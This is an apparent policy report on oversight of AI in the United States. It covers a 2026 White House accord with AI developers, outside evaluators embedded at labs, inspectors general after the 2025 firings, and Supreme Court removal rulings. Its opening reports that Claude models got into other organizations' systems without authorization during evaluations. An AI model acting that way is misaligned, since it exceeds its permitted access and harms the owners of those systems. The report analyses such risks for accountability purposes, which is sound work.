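While the center was losing its ability to speak publicly, Trump and the heads of leading AI developers signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI, because SpaceX now owns it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign.

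The signing followed a run of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies made four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

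1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
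4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive the reports and see that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that the government might later make the commitments law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was "almost like a constitution, in a way," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

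Five days later Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had also suggested a ten-person board to police AI safety, without naming candidates. The task force of senior officials has far more standing in government than the testing center, but it is not independent of the president, who can dismiss Clayton at will.

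The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies added some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is softer. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

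### Who hires the auditor and who reads the report

Each company chooses its own auditor. The four commitments require the auditor to be independent but do not define "independent", so a firm that also sells the company other services might qualify. The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The commitments do not require that the findings be published or sent to the testing center, the task force or Congress.

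The design resembles corporate accounting, where companies also hire and pay their outside auditors. But after the Enron scandal, Congress added legal duties to that arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A public company's independent audit committee must hire the auditor, a separate oversight board inspects the audit firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The companies that signed the accord have copied the committee and the auditor but not the legal duties.

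The board committee is the weakest part when the government favors a release. Nvidia's board, for example, acknowledged input from senior officials when it reinstated Huang. A committee drawn from such a board might stand up to the company's managers but struggle to resist a president who wants a product released.

Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump called the accord morally binding. The deadlines are also easy to meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, hold its board meeting in January and be in full compliance before the auditor has examined any models.

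The dates still have some value. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement." Reporters can ask each company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor, and they can read the roadmap, the only item the companies must announce. Breaking a public promise may also carry some legal risk, because federal and state consumer laws forbid companies from deceiving their customers. A state attorney general could bring a case without the president's permission, but would have to prove that the promise misled people, and vague promises are hard to enforce.

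The administration could punish a company in other ways, such as by withholding contracts or imposing export controls, but it has political reasons to be gentle. According to The Straits Times, some of the biggest personal donations that the pro-Trump political committee MAGA Inc. received in 2025 came from people who run or invest in AI companies, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. These donations are a reason not to leave enforcement entirely to the officials who would have to confront the donors, though they do not prove that anyone bought leniency.

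*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American stockbrokers answer to a private body, FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. But FINRA works under a federal statute, and the commission reviews its rules. An AI body without a statute would have only the powers its members agreed to give it, and members could leave.

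Speed is the best argument for the accord. The deadline for hiring auditors is about three months after the signing, while the audits that Illinois law now requires do not begin until 2028. The companies can also revise a voluntary standard as their models change, without waiting for Congress. And a president who opposes regulation might sign a pact like this after refusing to sign a bill. For the next year or so, the realistic alternative may be no federal commitment, which makes the accord worth having. But a future president who disliked it could stop holding the meetings.

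### Evaluators who can publish

Some companies have gone further than the accord by letting outside researchers work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as Anthropic employees have. In November OpenAI let in researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, with an agreed scope for each organization. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The two companies' terms differ from each other, and differ more from those of the federal center and the accord's auditors.

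| Who examines the model | Who can refuse or end access | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| The federal testing center | The developer or the administration | The administration has halted public reports |
| An auditor under the accord | The company that hires it | No duty to publish; reports go to a board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
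| Anthropic's other evaluators | Anthropic | More limited publication rights than METR's |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most open in this group, though much depends on how the company uses its right to redact. A small redaction might remove only a password, or it might remove the number a reader most needs. OpenAI can redact confidential information, which could cover a lot because the company keeps most of its research private. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the report appears only after the model is in use.

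Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has no such protection or power, but it can publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential by law.

Officials told the testing center to stop publishing. The president cannot give METR's staff that order or dismiss them, because METR does not work for the president. An unwilling executive would have to put pressure on the companies instead. Several of them need export licenses or federal contracts, and a company under that pressure could narrow the evaluators' access or decline to renew it.

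## Inspectors general before and after the dismissals of 2025

On paper, inspectors general have far more protection than the AI testing center. They have a founding statute, a right to see their agency's records and a duty to publish their audits. Congress has strengthened the statute several times, often after a president or an agency had found a way around it. In January 2025, Trump ignored the statute's rule on dismissals and fired the inspectors general of most cabinet departments. A federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

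### How the 1978 Act works

The Inspector General Act of 1978 moved audits from the officials who ran the programs to a separate inspector general (IG) in each of 12 agencies. By July 2026 there were 70 IGs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president appoints 35 of them with Senate confirmation, including those of all the cabinet departments, and agency heads appoint the rest. The law requires IGs to be chosen for their integrity and skill in fields such as auditing and law, "without regard to political affiliation." Nearly all IGs serve without a fixed term, so until 2025 they usually stayed on when a new president took office.

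An IG decides what to audit, and the agency head cannot stop the work except for national security reasons at some departments. The IG hires the office's staff, takes confidential complaints from employees and has a right to the agency's records. An IG can subpoena documents only from outside the federal government, such as a vendor's test results when auditing an AI system. If the agency withholds its own records, the IG can only complain to the agency head and to Congress.

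IGs report to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year, each IG sends the agency head a summary of the office's work, and the head must pass it to Congress within 30 days, with comments but without changes. When an IG finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must forward the IG's report within seven days. The IGs covered by the Act, which include those of every cabinet department, must also post each audit online within three days of giving the agency the final version. The testing center never had a posting duty like this. But the IGs' duty applies only to final versions, so an IG who wants to spare the agency can shorten a draft or leave it unfinished.

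The president may remove an inspector general for any reason, but since 2008 has had to send both chambers of Congress written reasons 30 days in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* explains that Congress meant this notice to deter improper firings but not to limit the president's ultimate authority.

In 2022 Congress tightened the rule by requiring the notice to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons." The president generally cannot put the IG on leave during the 30-day notice period without finding that the IG poses a threat. When a post is vacant, the IG's designated deputy takes over. The president can substitute only someone who already works in the IG community, and only after another 30 days' notice. The acting IG must tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working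 on when the previous IG left.

### Presidents of both parties tested the law

On his first day in office in 1981, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 serving IGs without a review of their performance. A Senate hearing established that the White House regarded the dismissals as a new president's prerogative and had told neither Congress nor the incoming department heads, according to GAO's *Review of Circumstances of the Mass Removal of Statutory Inspectors General* (1981). The Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the House committee responsible for IGs both objected. Reagan then renominated five of the IGs he had fired, and the dispute faded.

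Barack Obama was the first president to remove an IG under the 30-day rule. In June 2009 he told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, the IG for the agency that runs AmeriCorps, the national service program. Walpin had investigated the mayor of Sacramento, an Obama supporter. The White House put Walpin on paid leave for the 30 days and gave further reasons only after senators complained. Walpin sued to get his job back and lost.

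An agency can also impede an IG by withholding records. In 2010 the Justice Department and other agencies began vetting and redacting sensitive documents before giving them to their IGs, according to *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act*, by the watchdog group POGO. In July 2015 the Justice Department's legal office concluded that officials could give the department's IG wiretap, grand jury and credit information for "many, but not all" investigations, because the 1978 Act did not override the secrecy rules in other laws (Department of Justice, 2015). The IG replied that the opinion undermined the IG's independence (DOJ OIG, 2015).

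A Republican Congress overturned the opinion in December 2016 with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which gave IGs access to all the agency records they need. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, sponsored it with cosponsors from both parties, and Obama signed it. The fix came more than six years after the vetting began, even though Congress was willing and the president did not resist.

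In 2020 Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's IG, and Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, who had told Congress about the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump's letter on Atkinson used nearly the same words as Obama's on Walpin. Trump also replaced the Transportation Department's acting IG with the head of one of the department's agencies, who kept that job and so was responsible for overseeing an agency he ran. The 2022 amendments were largely a response to these moves.

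Joe Biden was the first president to use the stricter rules, when he gave notice in 2024 that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board. He told Congress about a misconduct inquiry, but Senator Chuck Grassley thought the explanation was insufficient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025).

| Removal | Party control | Notice to Congress |
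|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1981: all 15 IGs | Divided | None in advance; the law did not yet require it |
| Obama, 2009: Walpin | Unified | 30 days, with a vague reason |
| Trump, 2020: Atkinson and Linick | Divided | 30 days, with a vague reason |
| Biden, 2024: Dickman | Divided | 30 days, with a fuller reason |
| Trump, 2025: 17 or 18 IGs | Unified | None |

Five episodes are too few to measure the effect of party control, but divided government did not stop presidents from firing IGs. Before 2025, presidents complied with the notice rule whether or not their party ran Congress. Compliance was also easy, since a vague sentence satisfied the rule until 2022.

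### The dismissals of January 2025

On the evening of January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent inspectors general two-sentence emails firing them immediately because of "changing priorities." News organizations counted 17 dismissals, and the Congressional Research Service counts 18. Agencies then cut off the fired officials' access to computers and buildings. Trump told reporters that he did not know them but had heard that some were unfair or performing badly.

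Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February. They had overseen the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and the Small Business Administration. They asked Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, to declare the firings void and stop the government from obstructing their work. At a hearing in March, a Justice Department lawyer conceded that Trump had not followed the Act's requirement to notify Congress, according to Good Morning America's *Trump probably 'violated the law' when he fired independent watchdogs, judge says*. The government argued that the restrictions intruded on the president's constitutional power to dismiss officials.

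On September 24, 2025, Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate the IGs. A court will usually order the government to undo something only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that money paid later could not make good. The IGs had a right only to 30 days' notice, not to keep their jobs, so they had lost 30 days of work, and Reyes held that this loss was not irreparable. She added that reinstatement would achieve little, because Trump could send Congress the notice and remove them again a month later. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes her description of the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach."

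Earlier in the case, Reyes had also asked what good reinstatement would do if the IGs spent the month on administrative leave. The 2022 amendments reduce that risk by barring such leave unless the president finds that the IG is a threat. A reinstated IG might have used the month to finish a report or hand over an investigation, but that would have benefited mainly Congress and the public, and the test concerns harm to the plaintiffs.

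This is largely why the notice rule failed. The rule exists so that Congress can ask why an IG is leaving and what will happen to open investigations, but it was the IGs who went to court. The statute does not declare a dismissal without notice void or set a penalty for one. Because the president could easily have complied, a court order to do so would have done little for the IGs he had fired.

The notice rule's defenders had expected political pressure to enforce it. When Congress passed the 2022 amendments, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power in Action* welcomed them as a way to make firing an IG politically harder without forbidding it. Under unified government, the political consequences were small. Grassley said that there might be good reasons for the firings and asked Trump to explain them. Rand Paul, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible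 for IGs, said that many of them needed replacing. Goldsmith (2025), in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, called these responses "weak stuff." Goldsmith, a law professor who had served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, thought the notice rule was probably unconstitutional.

Still, the notice would have mattered in this case. Trump would have had to write detailed reasons for dismissing each of 17 people whom he said he did not know. Their staff would have had a month to prepare, and Congress would have had something specific to dispute.

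Reyes left the IGs' claim for back pay undecided and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. After the two sides reported to her in July 2026, she told them to prepare their arguments for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and scheduled a conference for the week of August 24. A year and a half after losing their jobs, the IGs had won no relief as of July 22, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated the docket on its *Storch v. Hegseth* page.

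### Who took over

Goldsmith had expected the limits on acting IGs to matter more than the notice rule. The limits kept outsiders from becoming acting IGs, but the president could still choose among people inside the IG community. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. One of those he removed was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling a review of the department's staff cuts.

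Senate confirmation did not keep political allies out of the permanent posts either. The Republican Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as that department's IG. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, became IG of the Labor Department. He later appeared with Trump at a campaign event and told the audience to "vote every Republican you can find," according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

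Mason's office matters for AI oversight because Veterans Affairs runs dozens of high-impact AI systems. NOTUS, a news site, obtained drafts showing that Mason had cut sections about the loss of primary care doctors from a report before publication. She told staff the material was outside the report's scope. Mason confirmed that she had ended the office's public alerts about urgent problems, which she called burdensome and ineffective. She also confirmed that she now briefs congressional committees only when a report comes out, and only if they ask. People in her office told NOTUS that the secretary's office had asked for both changes. Mason said she passes on the secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions herself.

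Much of NOTUS' account relies on unnamed current and former employees, some of whom may resent their new bosses. But the drafts and Mason's statements show that an IG can give the agency what it wants without breaking the publication rules. If the IG leaves out a finding that a department dislikes about its software, the department does not need to suppress the audit.

### Fewer people and fewer reports

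The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) has the best available figures on IGs' work since the dismissals. The Partnership, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, took its figures from the reports that cabinet departments' IGs publish twice a year, and compared the six months from October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020–2024. The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. Eleven IGs published fewer audits and two published more. The Education Department's IG had the largest fall in audits, at 66%.

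These figures count a review of a whole program and a check on a single building as one report each, so they measure the number of reports, not their importance. The Partnership does not address the 43-day government shutdown that took up nearly a quarter of those six months. If most auditors had stopped work for that long, the shutdown alone could have produced a 15% drop. The comparison years may also have been unusually busy, since IGs were then pursuing fraud in pandemic relief programs.

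Using federal personnel data, the Partnership found that by May 31, 2026 the average cabinet department's IG office had 19% fewer people than in December 2024. The deepest cuts were at Treasury (31%), Education (28%) and Housing and Urban Development (25%). These three offices also had the steepest drops in investigative reports, at 55%, 54% and 59% respectively. A government-wide shutdown does not easily explain why reports fell so much more there than at other offices. Three offices are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that losing staff reduced their output.

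Vacancies have also risen. In *Weakening the watchdogs*, also for the Partnership, Chris Piper found in the first half of 2026 that more than 70% of the IG posts requiring Senate confirmation had no confirmed holder, up from 32% when Trump took office. The starting figure was already high because Biden had left so many posts open. An acting IG has the same legal powers as a permanent one, and many are career staff who take independence seriously. But acting IGs who want the permanent job have a reason not to upset the people who will fill it.

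Trump asked for cuts, but Congress has kept average funding for the cabinet departments' IG offices from falling since fiscal 2024. Staffing still fell, because the administration can offer employees money to leave and keep their posts empty without a vote in Congress. The administration's 2027 budget proposes to cut funding for the Commerce Department's IG, the internal watchdog for the AI testing center, to 21% below the 2024 level. The 1978 Act lets an IG object in public. The Transportation Department's IG used that right to warn Congress that a proposed 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

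Staff cuts like these could fall heavily on AI audits. The law requires IGs to review certain areas every year, such as information security, and an office that loses a fifth of its staff will probably protect that work first. It can more easily postpone an audit of a single benefits algorithm, which also requires staff who understand the software.

### An IG who kept his job but not his access

Trump did not fire Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, whom he had appointed in his first term. The department still delayed or denied requests for information from Cuffari's office more than 20 times in one six-month period in 2025, NOTUS reported. In some cases the department gave "management preference" as the reason.

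That is not a recognized exception to the 2016 law, which entitles an IG to the agency's records. But the law provides no quick way to force a department to comply, and an IG cannot subpoena the department. Cuffari's office could only publish the refusals, which it did, and hope that Congress would act. The department uses face recognition and other software in immigration enforcement, and without access to its databases, an auditor cannot check how often such a system is wrong or whom it affects.

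The office's reports also reached the public late. Its report for April to September 2025 came out nine months after the period ended, about five months after the legal deadline, according to the Partnership. Three lapses in the office's funding explain part of the delay.

### The budget office and the IGs' council

The IGs share some services through the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. It trains auditors, recommends candidates for vacant posts, investigates complaints against IGs and runs oversight.gov, where most IGs publish their reports. The council is funded mainly by the IGs, who each pay a share into a common fund from the money Congress gives them.

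The council cannot spend from that fund until OMB apportions it. In September 2025 OMB officials decided not to apportion it for the new fiscal year, and the council closed for more than a month. Oversight.gov went offline, along with the websites the council hosted for a number of IGs. The public lost access to many of those IGs' past audits and to their web forms for reporting fraud. OMB released money in November.

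Congress had not passed a law to close the council, and the IGs had already paid for it. The law gives the larger IG offices their own appropriations, which makes it harder for a department to divert their money. But the shared website depended on one decision by a White House office, whose deputy director for management also serves as the council's executive chair.

The council had failings too. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) examined how the council polices misconduct by IGs and their senior staff. From October 2020 to March 2025, the council's integrity committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports. Anyone can complain, so the number of complaints isn't very informative, but 15 reports from 460 cases in four and a half years is not many. GAO recommended changes to make the committee's work more consistent.

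The House bill would go much further by abolishing the council, and NOTUS reports that it would move some of the council's duties to OMB. IGs would then rely on OMB, which cut off the council's funding in 2025, for shared services. If OMB also took over complaints against IGs, the White House would gain influence over investigations of the officials who audit its agencies.

### Reports that still came out

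IG offices have continued to publish findings that embarrass the administration. In December 2025 the Pentagon's IG office reported on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the commercial messaging app Signal to share details of planned air strikes in Yemen. It found that Hegseth had violated department policy by using a personal phone and an unapproved app, and that the messages could have endangered American pilots if an enemy had intercepted them. The office did this work under an acting head because Trump had fired the Pentagon's IG, Robert Storch, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit. Hegseth refused an interview and said the report exonerated him.

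The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee requested the inquiry. An acting IG who might have hesitated to investigate the defense secretary unprompted could point to this bipartisan request. But NOTUS reported in 2026 that many IG employees were keeping quiet for fear of losing their jobs, and nobody can count the reports they decided not to write. Another IG, Paul Martin, had been fired from the US foreign aid agency the day after his office warned about the effects of dismantling it.

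Some IGs have also examined AI. In January 2025 Cuffari's office reported that Homeland Security had issued AI guidance and appointed a chief AI officer, but needed to do more to ensure that its staff used AI appropriately. A year later the Veterans Affairs IG's office warned in a preliminary memorandum, before finishing its review, that the department's health service was letting clinicians use AI chat tools without a formal way to track the risks to patients. Now that Mason has ended public alerts, a similar problem might stay private until the final report.

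The Pentagon's IG has jurisdiction over the military's targeting software, including what it used in the 2026 war with Iran, but the law gives an IG the least protection in this area. The defense secretary can block an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if blocking it is necessary for national security, and must then explain the decision to Congress. A committee run by the president's party could accept the explanation without a hearing, and one run by the other party could challenge it but might not get the records any sooner.

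### How much party control matters for IGs

The Partnership's figures cannot show whether IGs do less under unified government, because its 2020–2024 average mixes years of unified and divided government, and its comparison period combined unified government with mass dismissals, staff cuts and a shutdown. A better test would compare the same offices year by year across several presidencies, and would measure both how many reports they issued and whether agencies carried out the recommendations.

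Congress strengthened the Inspector General Act under divided government in 1988, 2008 and 2016, and under unified Democratic government in 2022, when the main target was a former Republican president. The sitting president signed the bill each time, so this history leaves open how Congress would repair the law against the wishes of a president who wants weaker inspectors general.

Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 election, as NPR reported, so from January 2027 they can reject Trump's IG nominees. Rejecting a nominee could prevent another appointment like Mason's, but it would leave an acting IG in charge, whom the president can choose from within the IG community.

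## Independent commissions after the Supreme Court's 2026 removal rulings

Members of independent commissions had much stronger protection against removal than the inspectors general whom Trump fired, who had a right only to 30 days' notice. For about 90 years, presidents could dismiss most commissioners only for serious failings, and judges were willing to enforce that limit. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning probably applies to dozens of similar agencies. The Court kept the limit for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Anyone designing an AI commission should now assume that the president can fire its members at any time.

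### How a commission slows a president down

Congress created the FTC in 1914, and its structure became the standard for commissions. The president appoints five commissioners to staggered seven-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The commissioners originally elected their own chair, but the president now chooses the chair from among them, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

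Because a commission has several members, a president must win over a majority, not just one official. The party limit makes it likely that at least one member is willing to object in public, and staggered terms spread appointments over more than one presidency. But a president who can fire commissioners at will can empty the other party's seats and cut any term short.

Suppose Congress creates an AI board with five seats and five-year terms, one ending each year, and a new president inherits no allies on it. If members can be removed only for cause, the president fills one seat in the first year and another in the second but still loses votes 3–2, and gains a majority only when a third term expires. The board can therefore resist for between two and three years of a four-year presidency, depending on the month terms end. With the FTC's seven-year terms, the third expiry would take between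 three and five years.

Without for-cause protection, the president can fire all five members on the first day. Replacements need Senate confirmation, because the general law on acting officials does not cover most commission seats, but a friendly Senate could confirm them quickly. The president may not need replacements if the existing members would rather change their votes than lose their jobs. If one member is already the president's ally and the board has no quorum rule, firing the other four puts that ally in charge the same day.

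Trump was about to gain a majority on the FTC without firing anyone. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when he took office in January 2025. The former chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as outgoing chairs customarily do, and Trump nominated a replacement whose confirmation would give him a 3–2 majority. In March, while that nomination was before the Senate, he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

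The FTC lost its minority commissioners, who could read the agency's files, question its staff and publish dissents. On an AI board, minority members might be the only people who both know about a failed safety test and want to talk about it.

### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Collins*

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat whose party controlled Congress, fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC. Roosevelt's one-line letter gave no cause. Humphrey died soon after, and his executor sued for back pay.

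Roosevelt had reason to expect to win, because *Myers v. United States* (1926) had held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president dismissed a postmaster. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him. It distinguished a postmaster, whose work was purely executive, from an FTC commissioner. The FTC filled in the details of a general law and wrote reports for Congress, which the Court called "quasi-legislative" work. It also heard charges against companies and advised courts on remedies, which was "quasi-judicial." In the Court's view, the FTC therefore exercised no part of the president's executive power, and Congress could protect its members from dismissal at will. The Court also reasoned that someone who serves at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence."

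Congress took the ruling as permission to protect members of other agencies from removal. Within weeks, the House added the same protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and dozens of other agencies eventually received it. Later justices doubted the ruling's reasoning but left most of the protections in place. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that even the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree, but in the same case it upheld for-cause protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials.

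In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down for-cause protection for the bureau's single director and sharply narrowed *Humphrey's* to cover only expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, even though that agency had narrower powers. After *Collins*, Congress could not have protected the lone head of an AI agency from removal without cause, however modest the agency's job. A five-member AI commission still looked safe, and in *Seila Law* Chief Justice John Roberts had suggested that Congress could fix the consumer bureau by giving it several members.

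### What the Court held in *Slaughter*

Trump told Slaughter that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove her. He did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct. A district judge ordered her reinstatement under *Humphrey's*, but the Supreme Court suspended the order and then ruled for Trump, 6–3.

Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who wields it. The FTC wields it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*, except the idea that an agency with "no part of the executive power" might fall outside the rule. An AI commission that could license models, fine developers or order a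 recall would plainly have executive power.

The two sides also disagreed about history. In 1789 the First Congress debated whether the president could dismiss the head of the new foreign affairs department, and Roberts read the outcome as recognizing a power that Congress cannot limit. Sotomayor answered that the House had debated whether the president could remove officers at all, not whether Congress could set conditions. She pointed out that impeachment is the only removal procedure in the Constitution's text. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and she counted more than a dozen presidents who had accepted them.

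The majority declined to say exactly where executive power ends, but Roberts mentioned several offices that might fall outside the ruling:

- Bodies that only investigate and inform, to help Congress legislate.
- Private organizations with a congressional charter, such as the Boy Scouts.
- The Federal Reserve, because of its history.
- The judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The Court left their protection for another day.

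Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it had only five votes. He did join an earlier passage in which Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president. For someone designing an AI watchdog, that passage is the most useful in the opinion.

Lower-ranking officials may also be at risk. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The majority did not address civil servants, and older decisions allowing Congress to protect some junior officers still stand. But the people who test AI models and audit government software are mostly civil servants, so if a later case removes their protection, an AI body could lose its technical staff as easily as its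 leaders.

The ruling also affects AI companies immediately. The FTC's commissioners can sue a developer that deceives consumers by breaking a public safety promise, but they now know the president can fire them for suing. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038. He alleged that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the board. The justices voted 5–4 to leave in place a lower court's order keeping her in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote this opinion as well, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The ruling is interim and does not settle whether the allegations are true.

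Roberts justified the different treatment mainly through history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and its private shareholders chose its directors. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, 20 of them chosen by its private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even the suspicion of political manipulation would destroy confidence in such a bank. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had deliberately kept monetary policy away from presidents, and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and the privately owned regional banks help make its policy.

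An AI body would have trouble claiming the same exception. Congress could give it an independent budget and private participants, but it would still lack a predecessor from the 1790s. Housing an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve would not easily solve the problem either, because Roberts cautioned in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy."

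The best argument for an AI exception is that a safety tester's results are useful only if people trust the tester. If a president can fire the testers, a favorable result may mean only that they were afraid. This argument closely resembles Hamilton's point about banks. But Sotomayor made a similar argument about nuclear energy, workplace safety and consumer products, and asked why only monetary policy should get special treatment. The majority did not accept that argument for those fields, which have far longer records of independent regulation than AI does.

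*Cook* shows what for-cause protection still provides where it survives. The majority rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the president's reasons at all. It held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!" was not enough. The majority also held that a judge can keep a governor in office during the litigation, so a president cannot win by outlasting the lawsuit. The judge in the fired inspectors general's case did not grant them that relief.

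### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the nearest existing model for a board that examines the government's own AI. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It examines how counterterrorism programs, including surveillance, affect privacy and civil liberties. Surveillance agencies use software to search huge collections of personal data, so the board already handles many of the questions a government AI auditor would face. It has access to secret programs and advises the president and Congress, but it cannot order an agency to stop a program.

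The board has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. Members serve six-year terms and may stay for up to a year afterwards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The board's statute has no clause limiting dismissals. Such omissions were once common for bodies that people regarded as independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the Securities and Exchange Commission has no such clause either, and that this had rarely mattered.

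On January 21, 2025, a White House personnel official emailed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to ask for their resignations within two days, and the White House dismissed those who refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). All three Democrats lost their seats. That left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer take formal votes. The dismissals did not require a vote in Congress, where Republicans controlled both chambers.

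Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. Walton found that the board's "structure and function clearly indicate" that Congress meant to restrict removal (quoted in Nonprofit Issues, *DC Court voids termination of directors*). The board's history lends this some support, because when Congress rebuilt the board in 2007, it dropped the original 2004 statute's statement that members served at the president's pleasure.

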